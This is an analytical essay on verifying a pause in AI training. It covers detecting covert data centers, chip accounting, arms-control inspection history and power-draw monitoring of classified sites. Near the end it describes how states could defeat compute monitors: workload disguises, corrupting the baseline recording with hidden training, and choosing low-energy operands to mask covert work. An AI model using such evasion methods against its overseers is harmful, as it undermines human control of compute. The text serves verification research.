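The chips in a site of 10,000 H100s draw 7 megawatts. Other server parts, the network and the cooling roughly double this to about 15 megawatts, as much as 12,000 American homes use. The table scales this figure to smaller and larger sites, and its last column shows how hard Scher and colleagues think each size is to find.

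| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 megawatts | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 15 megawatts | 28 hours | 117 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.5 megawatts | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 150 kilowatts | 117 days | 32 years | Hard, especially below this size |
| 16 | 24 kilowatts | 2 years | 200 years | Hard |

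These judgments are informed guesses, and the one for 10,000 chips matters most. The Federation of American Scientists' method is for sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, enough to run more than 30,000 H100s. The Federation warns that smaller data centers may sit in existing buildings or city centers and lack the usual signs. A 10,000-chip site, at about 15 megawatts, is well below that range, and many ordinary factories use as much power. Scher and colleagues may still be right, because intelligence agencies also have sharper images, intercepted messages and informants, but published evidence does not show that satellites alone could find a site that small.

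Newer chips also reduce the space and electricity a site needs to reach a fixed limit in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's B200 does the FP8 work of more than two H100s and draws about 1,000 watts, so B200s could supply 10,000 H100-equivalents with only about 60 to 65% of the power that H100s would need.

Which detection methods work also depends on the site's size. Scher and colleagues rate satellites and power monitoring as very useful to foreign inspectors for sites with 10,000 or more chips. At 1,000 chips, they rate satellites as somewhat useful and no longer include power monitoring. They rate supply records and whistleblowers as very useful at every size down to 16 chips. The whistleblower rating seems optimistic for small sites, which need fewer people, so a government can choose them more carefully. The Soviet Union told very few of Vector's employees what the institute was really for.

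The draft treaty's suggested timetable for registering chips follows the same arithmetic. Authorities would have to register sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10, above 100 by day 100, and above 16 within two years. Each deadline is about how long a site of that size would take to finish a 10^24 FLOP run, the draft's ceiling. The authors acknowledge that a staged schedule would also give states more opportunity to hide chips.

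A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under four months. The run would use about 20 times as many operations as training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B did, a model that Scher and colleagues list among the near-frontier models of 2025.

To match a leading AI company in four months, a defence ministry would also need the data, the training methods and people who know how to use them. Companies also use a lot of computing power on experiments before the final training run. A ministry that already employed an AI company's staff, or held a copy of its latest model, would have much less to work out for itself.

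### Counting chips instead of looking for buildings

Because a small site is hard to spot, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centers. Inspectors would first establish where all the chips are, then make sure that none leave and that every new one goes to a monitored site. In principle the check is a subtraction:

unaccounted-for chips = chips made or imported − exported − destroyed − declared

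Tracking new chips is the easier half of the job because few factories make advanced chips. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, monitoring would start in the factory and include the special memory that AI chips need. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Governments would give 14 days' notice before moving chips and update their registers at least every 90 days. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, so that nobody could write off chips and repair them later.

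Chips that already exist are a bigger problem. Smuggling into China gives some idea of the scale. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total and 3% of the world's.

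Indictments and news reports cover almost 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents. Many of these allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China. To estimate what investigators had missed, Epoch AI assumed that they had detected about a quarter of all diversion, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its median estimate was 530,000. A separate estimate of 700,000 was based on the number of resellers in China and how much they sold. The rough agreement is encouraging, but both estimates involve a lot of guesswork.

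Most of these chips are probably not in a secret military program. Selling them is legal inside China, so their owners have little reason to hide them from Beijing, and a Chinese government that joined a pause could register many of them. The estimate is better evidence of how poorly outsiders can count chips without the host country's help, since Epoch AI's low and high figures differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 130 sites of 10,000 each.

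Even a very good count would leave enough chips uncounted for a secret program. If 660,000 is 3% of the world's stock, the total was about 22 million at the end of 2025. A census that found 99.9% of it would miss 22,000, enough for two such sites. Scher and colleagues similarly say that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total.

Trade records can narrow the uncertainty because the exporting and importing countries both record the same shipment. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap it calls consistent with smuggling. Customs records also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, so investigators can use a mismatch to decide where to look, but it proves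 little by itself.

Legal sales may leave better records in future. To get a US license to sell certain advanced chips to China, a seller must identify and document downstream users, restrict resale, and prevent unauthorized remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes these safeguards as a shift from strict exclusion to managed access and questions whether the US can enforce them. The records would also leave out chips that China makes itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its computing power without a scheme to identify customers, and expresses only the hope that the US government has a credible secret estimate.

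Some researchers are more confident. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, even on pessimistic assumptions, though some would need major investment first. Its findings are especially positive for rules on AI work in data centers. But Baker and colleagues treat checking known data centers and searching for hidden ones as separate tasks. Success at the first would not guarantee success at the second, because inspectors can't attach monitoring devices to chips that nobody has found.

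### How better training methods shrink the site

A secret program would also need fewer chips each year as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold yearly gain, which is an older estimate. Ho and colleagues (2025) put it at about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

If 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach a given capability in 117 days when a pause begins, and methods improve by a factor of r each year, then t years into the pause, reaching it in 117 days would take 10,000 ÷ r^t H100-equivalents.

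| Years into the pause | Chips needed at threefold progress | Chips needed at sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,300 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 280 |
| 3 | 370 | 46 |
| 4 | 120 | 8 |

At threefold annual progress, the site takes about two years to shrink from a size that intelligence agencies can probably find to one they may not. At sixfold annual progress, this takes about 15 months. After three years, a program of 46 chips would be in the range that Scher and colleagues consider hard to find, and its server racks would fit in a large room.

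For this reason they want to ban research into better training methods as well as large training runs. If a ban cut progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, the site would take more than 11 years to shrink from 10,000 chips to 100. At a factor of six a year, it would take about two and a half years. The factor of 1.5 is only an illustration, because nobody knows how well such a ban would work.

Inspectors could check for forbidden research by interviewing researchers and by requiring that the smaller runs still allowed use only approved methods. A declared run that used an unapproved method would suggest that someone had been doing restricted research. The treaty's technical staff would also test the resulting models to see whether the same number of operations was producing stronger ones.

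A ban would not directly stop research inside a secret program, but it would limit what the program could learn from everyone else. Published research is available to every government, including one that is cheating. Under a ban, a secret program would have only its own discoveries, made by a small staff with few chips for experiments.

In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, people who take the risk seriously disagreed about how much this matters. One commenter wanted to stop researchers from sharing discoveries, because an efficient enough method could make limits on large data centers useless. Another expected better methods to help small sites only to a limited extent, estimating that about 90% of progress in methods depends on having a lot of computing power. If that estimate is right, the table exaggerates how fast a secret site could shrink.

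The first commenter also suggested placing Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. A third participant objected that both governments would then learn of any very efficient method, and each could secretly use it. The objection has some merit, because governments are better able than anyone else to run a secret program. Inspectors would have to recognize a forbidden method without learning enough to use it.

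### How long a program would have to stay hidden

Discovery takes time, so a program's chance of success depends on how long it is exposed. Suppose that other governments have a 30% chance each year of finding a particular site. The figure is invented, but it makes the arithmetic concrete. The chance of finding the site within t years is

1 − 0.7^t

A 117-day run lasts 0.32 years, which gives about an 11% chance of detection. If the government first has to spend two years buying chips and building the site, the program could be detected at any time over 2.32 years, and the chance rises to about 56%. Other yearly chances of detection give the following results.

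| Yearly chance of discovery | During a 117-day run | During two years of construction and the run |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 11% |
| 10% | 3% | 22% |
| 30% | 11% | 56% |
| 60% | 25% | 88% |

There is no good evidence for choosing among these rows. Soviet biological weapons stayed hidden for 14 years before a defector gave a detailed account, which would fit a low yearly chance of detection. An AI site of 10,000 chips should be easier to find because it needs 15 megawatts of power, more than a germ laboratory does. Epoch AI's detection rate for smuggling doesn't help here, because it measures the share of all diverted chips that are detected, not how soon anyone would find a particular site.

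The chance of detection also probably changes from year to year. A secret program is probably most likely to be found during construction, which brings trucks, large orders and new workers, while a finished site may give few new signs. A constant 30% would then be too low for the construction period and too high for the training run.

Governments would also need time to stop a program after finding its site. If they needed 60 days to confirm a suspicion and act on it, they would have to find the site in the first 57 days of the run. At a 30% chance of detection per year, the chance of that is only about 5%. With two years of construction beforehand, it is still about 54%. Detection therefore works much better against a government that starts from nothing than against one that already has the chips.

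### Chips already in military hands

A military that owns 10,000 H100-equivalents when a pause begins can skip the stage at which others would be most likely to catch it, because it bought the chips, put up the building and hired the staff when all of this was legal. It may also have classified the details for ordinary reasons. Nothing visible has to change once the pause starts, since the site can keep the same staff and use the same amount of power.

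Rivals may know that a building exists but not that it contains AI chips, or they may know about the chips but not how they are being used. To learn how the chips are used, inspectors would need the kind of access to classified sites that armed forces resist giving. If the site is undeclared, inspectors would first have to identify it.

Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but that this could change as governments came to appreciate AI's strategic value. Neither the American nor the Chinese military has published a count of its chips. Chips that serve the Pentagon from company buildings would appear in company records, unlike chips in a government bunker, but those records may not show how much the chips are used for military work.

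Strider, a company that sells intelligence to businesses and governments, found in its *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) that at least 88 of 856 organizations involved in building AI data centers in China had documented ties to the military, the defence industry or bodies under US sanctions. Such a tie could fall well short of running a military data center, and the United States also sanctions civilian companies. This suggests that military and civilian computing would be hard to separate in a Chinese register, but it doesn't show how many chips the military controls.

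A hidden stock of chips would shrink as chips failed, since replacements would be hard to get once inspectors were tracking new production. But the program could still become more capable, because AI methods could improve faster than chips fail. If a tenth of the 10,000 chips failed each year, about 6,600 would still work after four years. If methods became three times as efficient each year, those 6,600 could do what would have taken 530,000 chips at the start.

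The best time to count these chips is before a pause, while companies still have their sales records and governments have less reason to falsify theirs. Scher and colleagues want authorities to track every domestic site above 1,000 H100-equivalents before an agreement takes effect, and intelligence agencies to gather their own information on other countries' sites. They also ask governments not to build covert data centers in the meantime. Without an independent count from before the pause, inspectors would have to start from whatever number each military reported.

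## Why states refuse the inspections that would expose cheating

Inspectors searching a military data center for a forbidden training run might also learn which intelligence services use it, how many chips the army could call on in a crisis, and how often the equipment fails. Governments have rejected arms control agreements for fear of such leaks, sometimes when they had nothing forbidden to hide.

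### The trade-off between openness and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why rivals seldom agree to stop building weapons, even though an agreement should suit them both. When both build, they often end up about as secure as before, only poorer. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is not enough to explain this, because a government can remove that fear by letting the other side inspect. Inspectors who could go anywhere at any time would see cheating at once, so neither government would need to trust the other.

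Coe and Vaynman's answer is that inspectors also see things that would help their own side in a war. A team that checks a base for banned missiles may notice where its defenses are weak. A deal therefore needs a level of openness, t, that is high enough to expose cheating and low enough to be safe for the host:

t_detect ≤ t ≤ t_secure

Here t_detect is the least openness that would deter the host from cheating. The upper limit, t_secure, is the most openness at which the inspecting state would still rather keep the agreement than use what it learned to attack or outbuild the host. On a scale from 0 (sealed) to 1 (completely open), if t_detect is 0.5 and t_secure is 0.7, the two governments can settle on any level in between. If t_detect is instead 0.8, no level works, and they will not reach a deal even though both would gain from one.

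A simplified version of the host's choice shows what raises t_detect. Let G be what the host gains if it cheats successfully, L what it loses if others catch it in time, and p the chance that they do. Cheating doesn't pay when

p × L ≥ (1 − p) × G, or p ≥ G ÷ (G + L)

If a state would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose if caught, a 50% chance of discovery is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance must be 90%. Coe and Vaynman's full model also includes the cost and speed of arming. The transparency needed to deter cheating, which they call t_detect, rises when a state can arm quickly, when the new weapon would shift the balance of power, and when the weapon resembles civilian equipment. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons is easier to police than a complete ban, because one hidden bomb gives less advantage against a rival that has a hundred.

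If a secret AI program had a 30% chance of being discovered each year, a military that already had its chips would run only about an 11% risk of being caught during a 117-day training run. That risk would deter it only if the harm from getting caught were at least eight times the benefit of success.

The upper limit, t_secure, depends on what else inspectors would see. Inspecting a weapons factory in a closed country would expose many more secrets than inspecting a civilian power station in a country with a free press. If inspection revealed nothing of military use, t_secure would be 1, and Coe and Vaynman show that the two sides could then always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

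### Warships and missile silos

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships by treaty but never limited their aircraft or armies. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to what spies could see. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so states could count battleships without inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers, and only people inside the factories could have checked a limit.

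Britain opposed such inspections, partly out of embarrassment. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries didn't know about it. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defenses of the Philippines through inspections.

Satellites later made it possible to verify limits on missile forces without inspections, as spies had for battleships. In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze both superpowers' missile forces and verify the freeze with inspections, but the talks failed. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos, and the two governments signed the SALT I agreement without inspections. The agreement capped launchers, which satellites could see, instead of the missiles themselves.

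American officials had privately decided that the inspections in their own 1964 proposal were not in the American interest either. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman cite evidence that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse. In 1984, the year Vice President Bush presented his plan for chemical weapons inspections at any time and place, the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies opposed opening sensitive sites unrelated to chemical weapons. Public support for inspections is therefore weak evidence that a government would admit inspectors.

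The theory is hard to test because nobody can measure t_detect or t_secure directly. Coe and Vaynman infer them mostly from what officials wrote, and officials may cite fear of spying when they dislike a deal for other reasons. One of their cases suggests this happened before the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet leadership concluded that its armed forces were resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength, and it then accepted inspectors.

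### Three inspections or seven

The nuclear test ban talks are a good test of the theory because by early 1963 much of the argument was about how many on-site inspections to allow each year. After the moratorium of 1958–61 collapsed, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union kept negotiating a permanent ban. They could detect explosions in the air, under water and in space from a distance, but an underground test could look like an earthquake, and someone might have to visit the site to tell which it was.

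American officials at first wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, enough to check a fifth of the tremors they expected to remain unexplained, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). They later lowered the number to between eight and ten, then to seven, and President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Khrushchev offered two or three. Each government's number reflected how much doubt it would accept, and neither number came from a technical expert, as Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026).

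The American figure of 20 implies about 100 unexplained tremors a year. If ten of them were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would have a 27% chance of reaching at least one test, seven visits 53%, and twenty visits 90%. Real inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious sites first, so the chances would have been higher in all three cases. Seven visits would still have given noticeably more assurance than three, but the difference was hardly large enough to decide the fate of a treaty.

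Khrushchev often said that more than three inspections a year would be "tantamount to spying", according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", which is close to what the British Admiralty had feared in 1932. Khrushchev had some reason for suspicion, because Eisenhower and his officials had seen inspections partly as a way to open Soviet society to outside observers. Kennedy tried to reassure him in a letter written in December 1962 and published the next month (Kennedy 1963, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*). He offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site and promised to keep the inspections separate from the search for other information.

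Fear of spies explains why Moscow wanted few inspections, but it doesn't explain very well why the talks broke down over the difference between three a year and seven, since a country that could safely admit three teams could probably have admitted seven. Confusion played a part. Soviet diplomats left conversations with the American negotiator Arthur Dean believing that Washington would accept two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, and there had been no interpreter. The American Joint Chiefs also wanted to continue testing regardless of the inspection rules. American scientists had for a time overestimated how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes, which made t_detect look higher than it was.

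In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three on-site inspections a year. The negotiators settled for a treaty, signed on August 5, that banned tests in the air, under water and in space, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Underground testing then became routine. The governments had in effect exempted the one kind of test that might have required them to admit inspectors. An AI pause could likewise limit large commercial data centers but not classified ones.

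### Spying through the inspectors in Iraq

Saddam Hussein had to admit inspectors after he lost the Gulf War, but his officials obstructed many of their visits. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons. After the 2003 invasion, US investigators concluded that Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam blocked inspectors mainly to protect himself. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him throughout this period. The security office that had hidden his weapons programs also guarded his life, and he slept in his palaces, which were big enough to conceal weapons work. Most of the visits he and his officials blocked were to places like these. On captured recordings, they discuss whether giving way to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

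Saddam's fear of spies was justified. The inspectors belonged to the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which relied on experts and equipment lent by governments. In January 1999 the Clinton administration confirmed that, at UNSCOM's request, it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. It passed on the parts about banned weapons and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Newspapers reported that the material helped American planners choose targets for the air strikes of December 1998. Officials called the intelligence a by-product of the inspectors' work and denied any joint effort to overthrow Saddam (Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*).

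A second operation was harder to defend. In 1996 American technicians set up a system to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarizes an account from unnamed officials, who said the technicians also hid antennas in the system to listen to Iraqi commanders. UNSCOM reportedly didn't know, and the eavesdropping had nothing to do with banned weapons. A White House spokesman acknowledged to CBS News that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not say whether it had told UNSCOM.

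Iraq had stopped the inspections in August 1998, before any of this became public, but the disclosures gave every other government a reason to suspect inspectors. A UN panel recommended that UNSCOM use UN employees where possible instead of experts on loan.

Coe and Vaynman believe that without the trade-off, Iraq would have opened up completely and the 2003 war would not have happened. The first claim is more convincing than the second. Iraq let inspectors return in late 2002, and the United States invaded even though they had entered presidential palaces and found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

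### What made START I inspections tolerable

Great powers have also accepted foreign inspectors at some of their most secret sites. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991 to cut their long-range nuclear weapons, was in force for 15 years, until December 2009. It allowed each side 28 inspections a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group. The two sides carried out hundreds of inspections. Teams of about ten Russians inspected nuclear missiles at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming.

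The inspectors had fairly little to find out, so t_detect was low. Both countries collected most of what they needed with satellites and other intelligence, and used inspections to confirm data the other side had already provided (Congressional Research Service, *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, 2011). The treaty also left each side as many as 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, so a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance of power.

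The rules also restricted what inspectors could see. Under the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 1 to the Inspection Protocol*, inspectors could confirm the number and type of declared items at a site and check that it held no others, using agreed size criteria. An inspector looking for a missile had no reason to search a space too small to hold one, such as a filing cabinet. Warhead inspections checked only that a missile carried no more warheads than its declared type allowed, and the host could cover the warheads first. Slides prepared for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee show that American escorts stayed with the Russian teams to enforce security rules.

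American monitors stayed at the gate of the Votkinsk factory in Russia, which built a permitted missile and had earlier built a similar-looking banned one. A general from the Pentagon's On-Site Inspection Agency told reporters that the monitors had already spent more than six years there under the earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Negotiators of that treaty had agreed on a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

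Political relations mattered as much as inspection procedures. START I took effect after the Cold War, when neither Washington nor Moscow expected the other to attack. Under its successor, New START, Russia stopped admitting American inspectors in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. Moscow had become less willing to accept inspections, even though they were no more intrusive than before.

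An AI agreement would have only some of these advantages. Chips can be counted, as missiles can, but they have many more uses. One cluster might serve commercial customers, analyze intercepted messages and train a forbidden model in the same week. Inspectors would have to look at the work itself to tell these uses apart. The limits might also be much tighter than START I's, because a single forbidden model could matter far more than an extra warhead.

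Under these conditions governments may agree to monitor civilian sites and leave military ones mostly alone, as Coe and Vaynman say happened in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Inspectors closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but had no routine access to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. They could ask to visit other sites, though a dispute over access could take more than three weeks to resolve. Coe and Vaynman defend the arrangement on the grounds that Iran would probably have rejected anything more open, and that imperfect monitoring can still deter cheating. That defence is weaker for AI if armed forces already have enough chips at military sites to train a dangerous model.

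### Better detection and better spying

Better technology could let monitors learn more from less access, but Daley cautions that it could also reveal more of what the host wants to keep secret. Monitors can use the software that spots a forbidden training run in a data center's records to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's chips are and how quickly the country could mobilize them for a war. The host must also consider what a rival could learn from stored records with the AI systems available five years from now.

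Better analysis therefore lowers both limits in Coe and Vaynman's inequality. For example, a deal is possible if t_detect is 0.6 and t_secure is 0.7. Suppose better software then lets monitors catch cheating with less access, so t_detect falls to 0.5. The same software also lets them extract more secrets from each record, so t_secure falls to 0.4. Because t_detect is now higher than t_secure, the two governments can no longer agree.

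Daley expects domestic politics to make this worse. A government that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it complies. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, and the fear of spying grows. The mechanism is plausible, but he has no measurements to show which limit would fall faster. Tools that reveal little beyond compliance could make a deal more likely.

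Because a cap would be so hard to verify, Daley examines a more modest agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare any training run above a set size before it began, and an undeclared run would be a violation. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep records that are hard to falsify. A joint technical body would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for managed access if something looked wrong. Both countries could still train larger models, but each would know in advance when the other was going to do so.

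A defence ministry would find advance warning easier to accept than a cap, because it would have to disclose a large training run beforehand but could still go ahead with it. Warning alone would not prevent a state monopoly, since a government could announce every run and keep every model to itself. Daley gives no separate rules for classified runs, and a ministry could object that even the date and size of a run were military secrets.

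Daley says this holds only if neither side expects a small lead to last. If each expects the other to catch up within a year or so, secrecy gains them little, and a surprise could push the rival into its own costly emergency program. A government that expects a permanent advantage would prefer secrecy.

Let q be the chance that a hidden run gives its owner a permanent lead, V the value of that lead, and C what the owner gains by avoiding a rival's panic. Warning the rival is the better choice only if q × V is less than C. If V is 100 times C, a government that puts q above 1% would rather keep quiet. The condition for warning would be hardest to meet if AI began to improve itself quickly, which is also when a warning would be most valuable. Daley assumes that the two sides could find terms they both prefer to no agreement, but says he has not shown this.

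### The case that great powers would never agree

Some critics think no design can overcome the problem. Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, argues that the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the European Union would not trust each other enough to stop, and would not want foreigners to inspect their most advanced hardware and software. He adds that even perfect detection would not help, because the countries that complied could not force a large power to do the same.

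Mueller's group tried to create a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks. The group found that people knew what was needed, but rival governments would not commit to it. This case is more relevant than most analogies because such a body would have threatened the same intelligence agencies as an AI inspectorate would.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), at the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish think tank near Washington, write in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China favors AI arms control "because Beijing intends to cheat". Their best argument is that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party could quietly let its own laboratories ignore it. China is also behind, so a slowdown that only the United States observed would help it catch up. They consider verification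 nearly impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any change an inspector could see.

Dodge and Hochberg have no direct evidence of Beijing's intentions on AI, so they reason from its conduct under trade agreements and from German and Soviet treaty violations. The Soviet germ weapons program shows that such cheating can happen on a very large scale. But the contrast with the United States is less complete than they suggest, since American officials also secretly reinterpreted their promises during the test moratorium and left biodefense projects out of their declarations. Their example of the versatile model is a good objection to banning certain uses of AI, but a much weaker one to limiting training, which takes many chips working together for weeks. Their own alternative, strict export controls, also requires the United States to know where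 the chips are.

Mueller's point about enforcement is harder to answer, because nobody could force the United States or China to open a military data center to inspectors. An agreement would last only while both countries preferred it to the race that would follow its collapse.

### How shared danger would change the incentive

People who favor a pause reply that governments have refused inspections because they expected to gain from the weapons. If leaders came to believe that a sufficiently capable AI could escape anyone's control, they would see a secret program as a danger to their own country too. That would shrink G, the gain from cheating in the earlier calculation. If G fell from three times the loss to a third of it, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would drop from 75% to 25%, and much less intrusive inspections would be enough.

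nacicankaya, who advocates verification research, concedes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that governments seem to favor acceleration and that being able to verify a deal would not by itself change their minds. The argument for building verification tools now is that if leaders did become alarmed, they would have little time to develop them.

The reply depends on leaders in both countries coming to fear their own models at about the same time. If American officials thought that only Chinese developers were careless, they would see a secret American program as a precaution. Each government would also have to believe that the other was afraid, which is difficult when both have reason to pretend. In a January 2026 memo, Secretary Hegseth ranked moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, which is evidence against such fear on the American side.

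Fear of runaway AI would also do little to raise t_secure, because a military data center would hold the same secrets as before, and a rival could still use them in an unrelated war.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 suggests that a shared fright can make a rival more willing to accept inspections, though perhaps not for long. A year earlier, the Soviet Union had gone back to insisting that each country rely on its own monitoring. On December 19, 1962, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year, but by mid-July 1963 he would accept none.

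## Checking classified data centers without revealing their secrets

Suppose a country that has joined a pause declares a military data center with 5,000 H100 chips. Its intelligence service says it uses the chips only to run existing models that translate intercepted calls and detect missile launchers in satellite images. The pause forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Inspectors must verify that no such run took place, but they must not learn whose calls the service intercepts, which launchers it has found, or its models' weights, the numbers set during training that would let a rival copy the models.

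With the 8-bit arithmetic and 50% efficiency assumed earlier, this site could finish a forbidden run in about 56 hours. That is a tiny part of what it can do in a year:

10^24 FLOP ÷ (5,000 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 31.5 million seconds) ≈ 0.006

Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 99% of the site's computing. If the ceiling were 10^26 FLOP, a forbidden run would take the site about 63% of the year. Inspectors could then leave half of the site's time unexplained, so a method that would fail at the lower ceiling may be good enough.

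### Managed access and information barriers

The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for inspecting places that hold secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. In a challenge inspection, the host country may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed chemical is present. It may also let inspectors pick a certain number of rooms at random instead of showing them every room. If it keeps inspectors out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that the room has nothing to do with the suspected violation. Governments have tried these rules only in exercises.

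Under managed access, inspectors at the data center would not learn what the chips had computed the week before. The convention also gives the host up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site, almost twice as long as the forbidden run would take. The owner of a data center can erase a training run completely, whereas traces of sarin can survive a clean-up. Inspectors would therefore need evidence collected while the chips were working.

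Nuclear disarmament researchers have worked on a similar problem. An inspector can confirm that an object is a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal the design. An *information barrier* is a closed system that takes the measurement, compares it with an agreed standard and shows only yes or no. Cankaya describes two of them in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and TRIS analyzes a compressed radiation spectrum on custom hardware.

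Both governments have to trust such a box. The host worries that it secretly stores or transmits the measurement, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to always show a yes. Cankaya, who works at MIRI, writes that three decades of research produced no electronics that both sides could trust, except extremely simple circuits. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. A box that checks AI work would be much more complicated than one that compares radiation spectra. Cankaya therefore proposes that each government supply its own computers, that all the computers receive the same data, and that an answer be released only if they agree.

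### Power readings

Electricity use is the easiest evidence to collect without touching the owner's software. Training repeats one cycle of calculation and updating many thousands of times, so a chip's current rises and falls in a rhythm that other work lacks. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports using a single chip's current to tell training from other work, with 97% accuracy on model families new to the software. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98% accuracy across nine types of chip.

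Disguises lowered these figures. Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to 43% against the most effective disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp's fell to as little as 48%, though a second test brought it back to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari also relied on counters built into the chips. A state that owns the chips might falsify the readings, so an external meter would suit a military site better.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried a stricter approach, recording the current of one Nvidia H200 chip during permitted work and flagging anything that looked different. To test this, he hid 188 bursts of training, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among ordinary work. The monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

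This result is encouraging, but the test was very small. The model had 168 million parameters, while the largest models have thousands of times as many and run on many chips at once. If each of the 5,000 chips had its own monitor with the same false alarm rate, inspectors would get about 570 false alarms an hour. They could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off many together, but nobody has tested this.

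The weak point is the recording of permitted work. Kimpson showed that an owner could corrupt it by training during the recording. The alarm threshold was set using 28 minutes of current measurements, and adding 90 seconds of training was enough to keep the monitor from detecting the best-hidden kind of training. The monitor still flagged undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with an ordinary training run would have thought it was working. To get an uncorrupted recording at the intelligence center, inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing at the time, which is what the recording was supposed to help them find out. Kimpson compares this to the problem of showing that a reference warhead is genuine.

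Each new kind of work also needs its own recording. In a crisis, analysts would start using new tools, which would set off the alarms just when the two governments were most suspicious of each other.

Power readings are less useful for measuring how much computing was done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the same 16-bit operation on an Nvidia A100 chip could use from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the numbers it multiplied. Inspectors have to allow for the higher figure, so an owner can run the declared work with numbers that take less energy to multiply and use the saved energy for hidden work.

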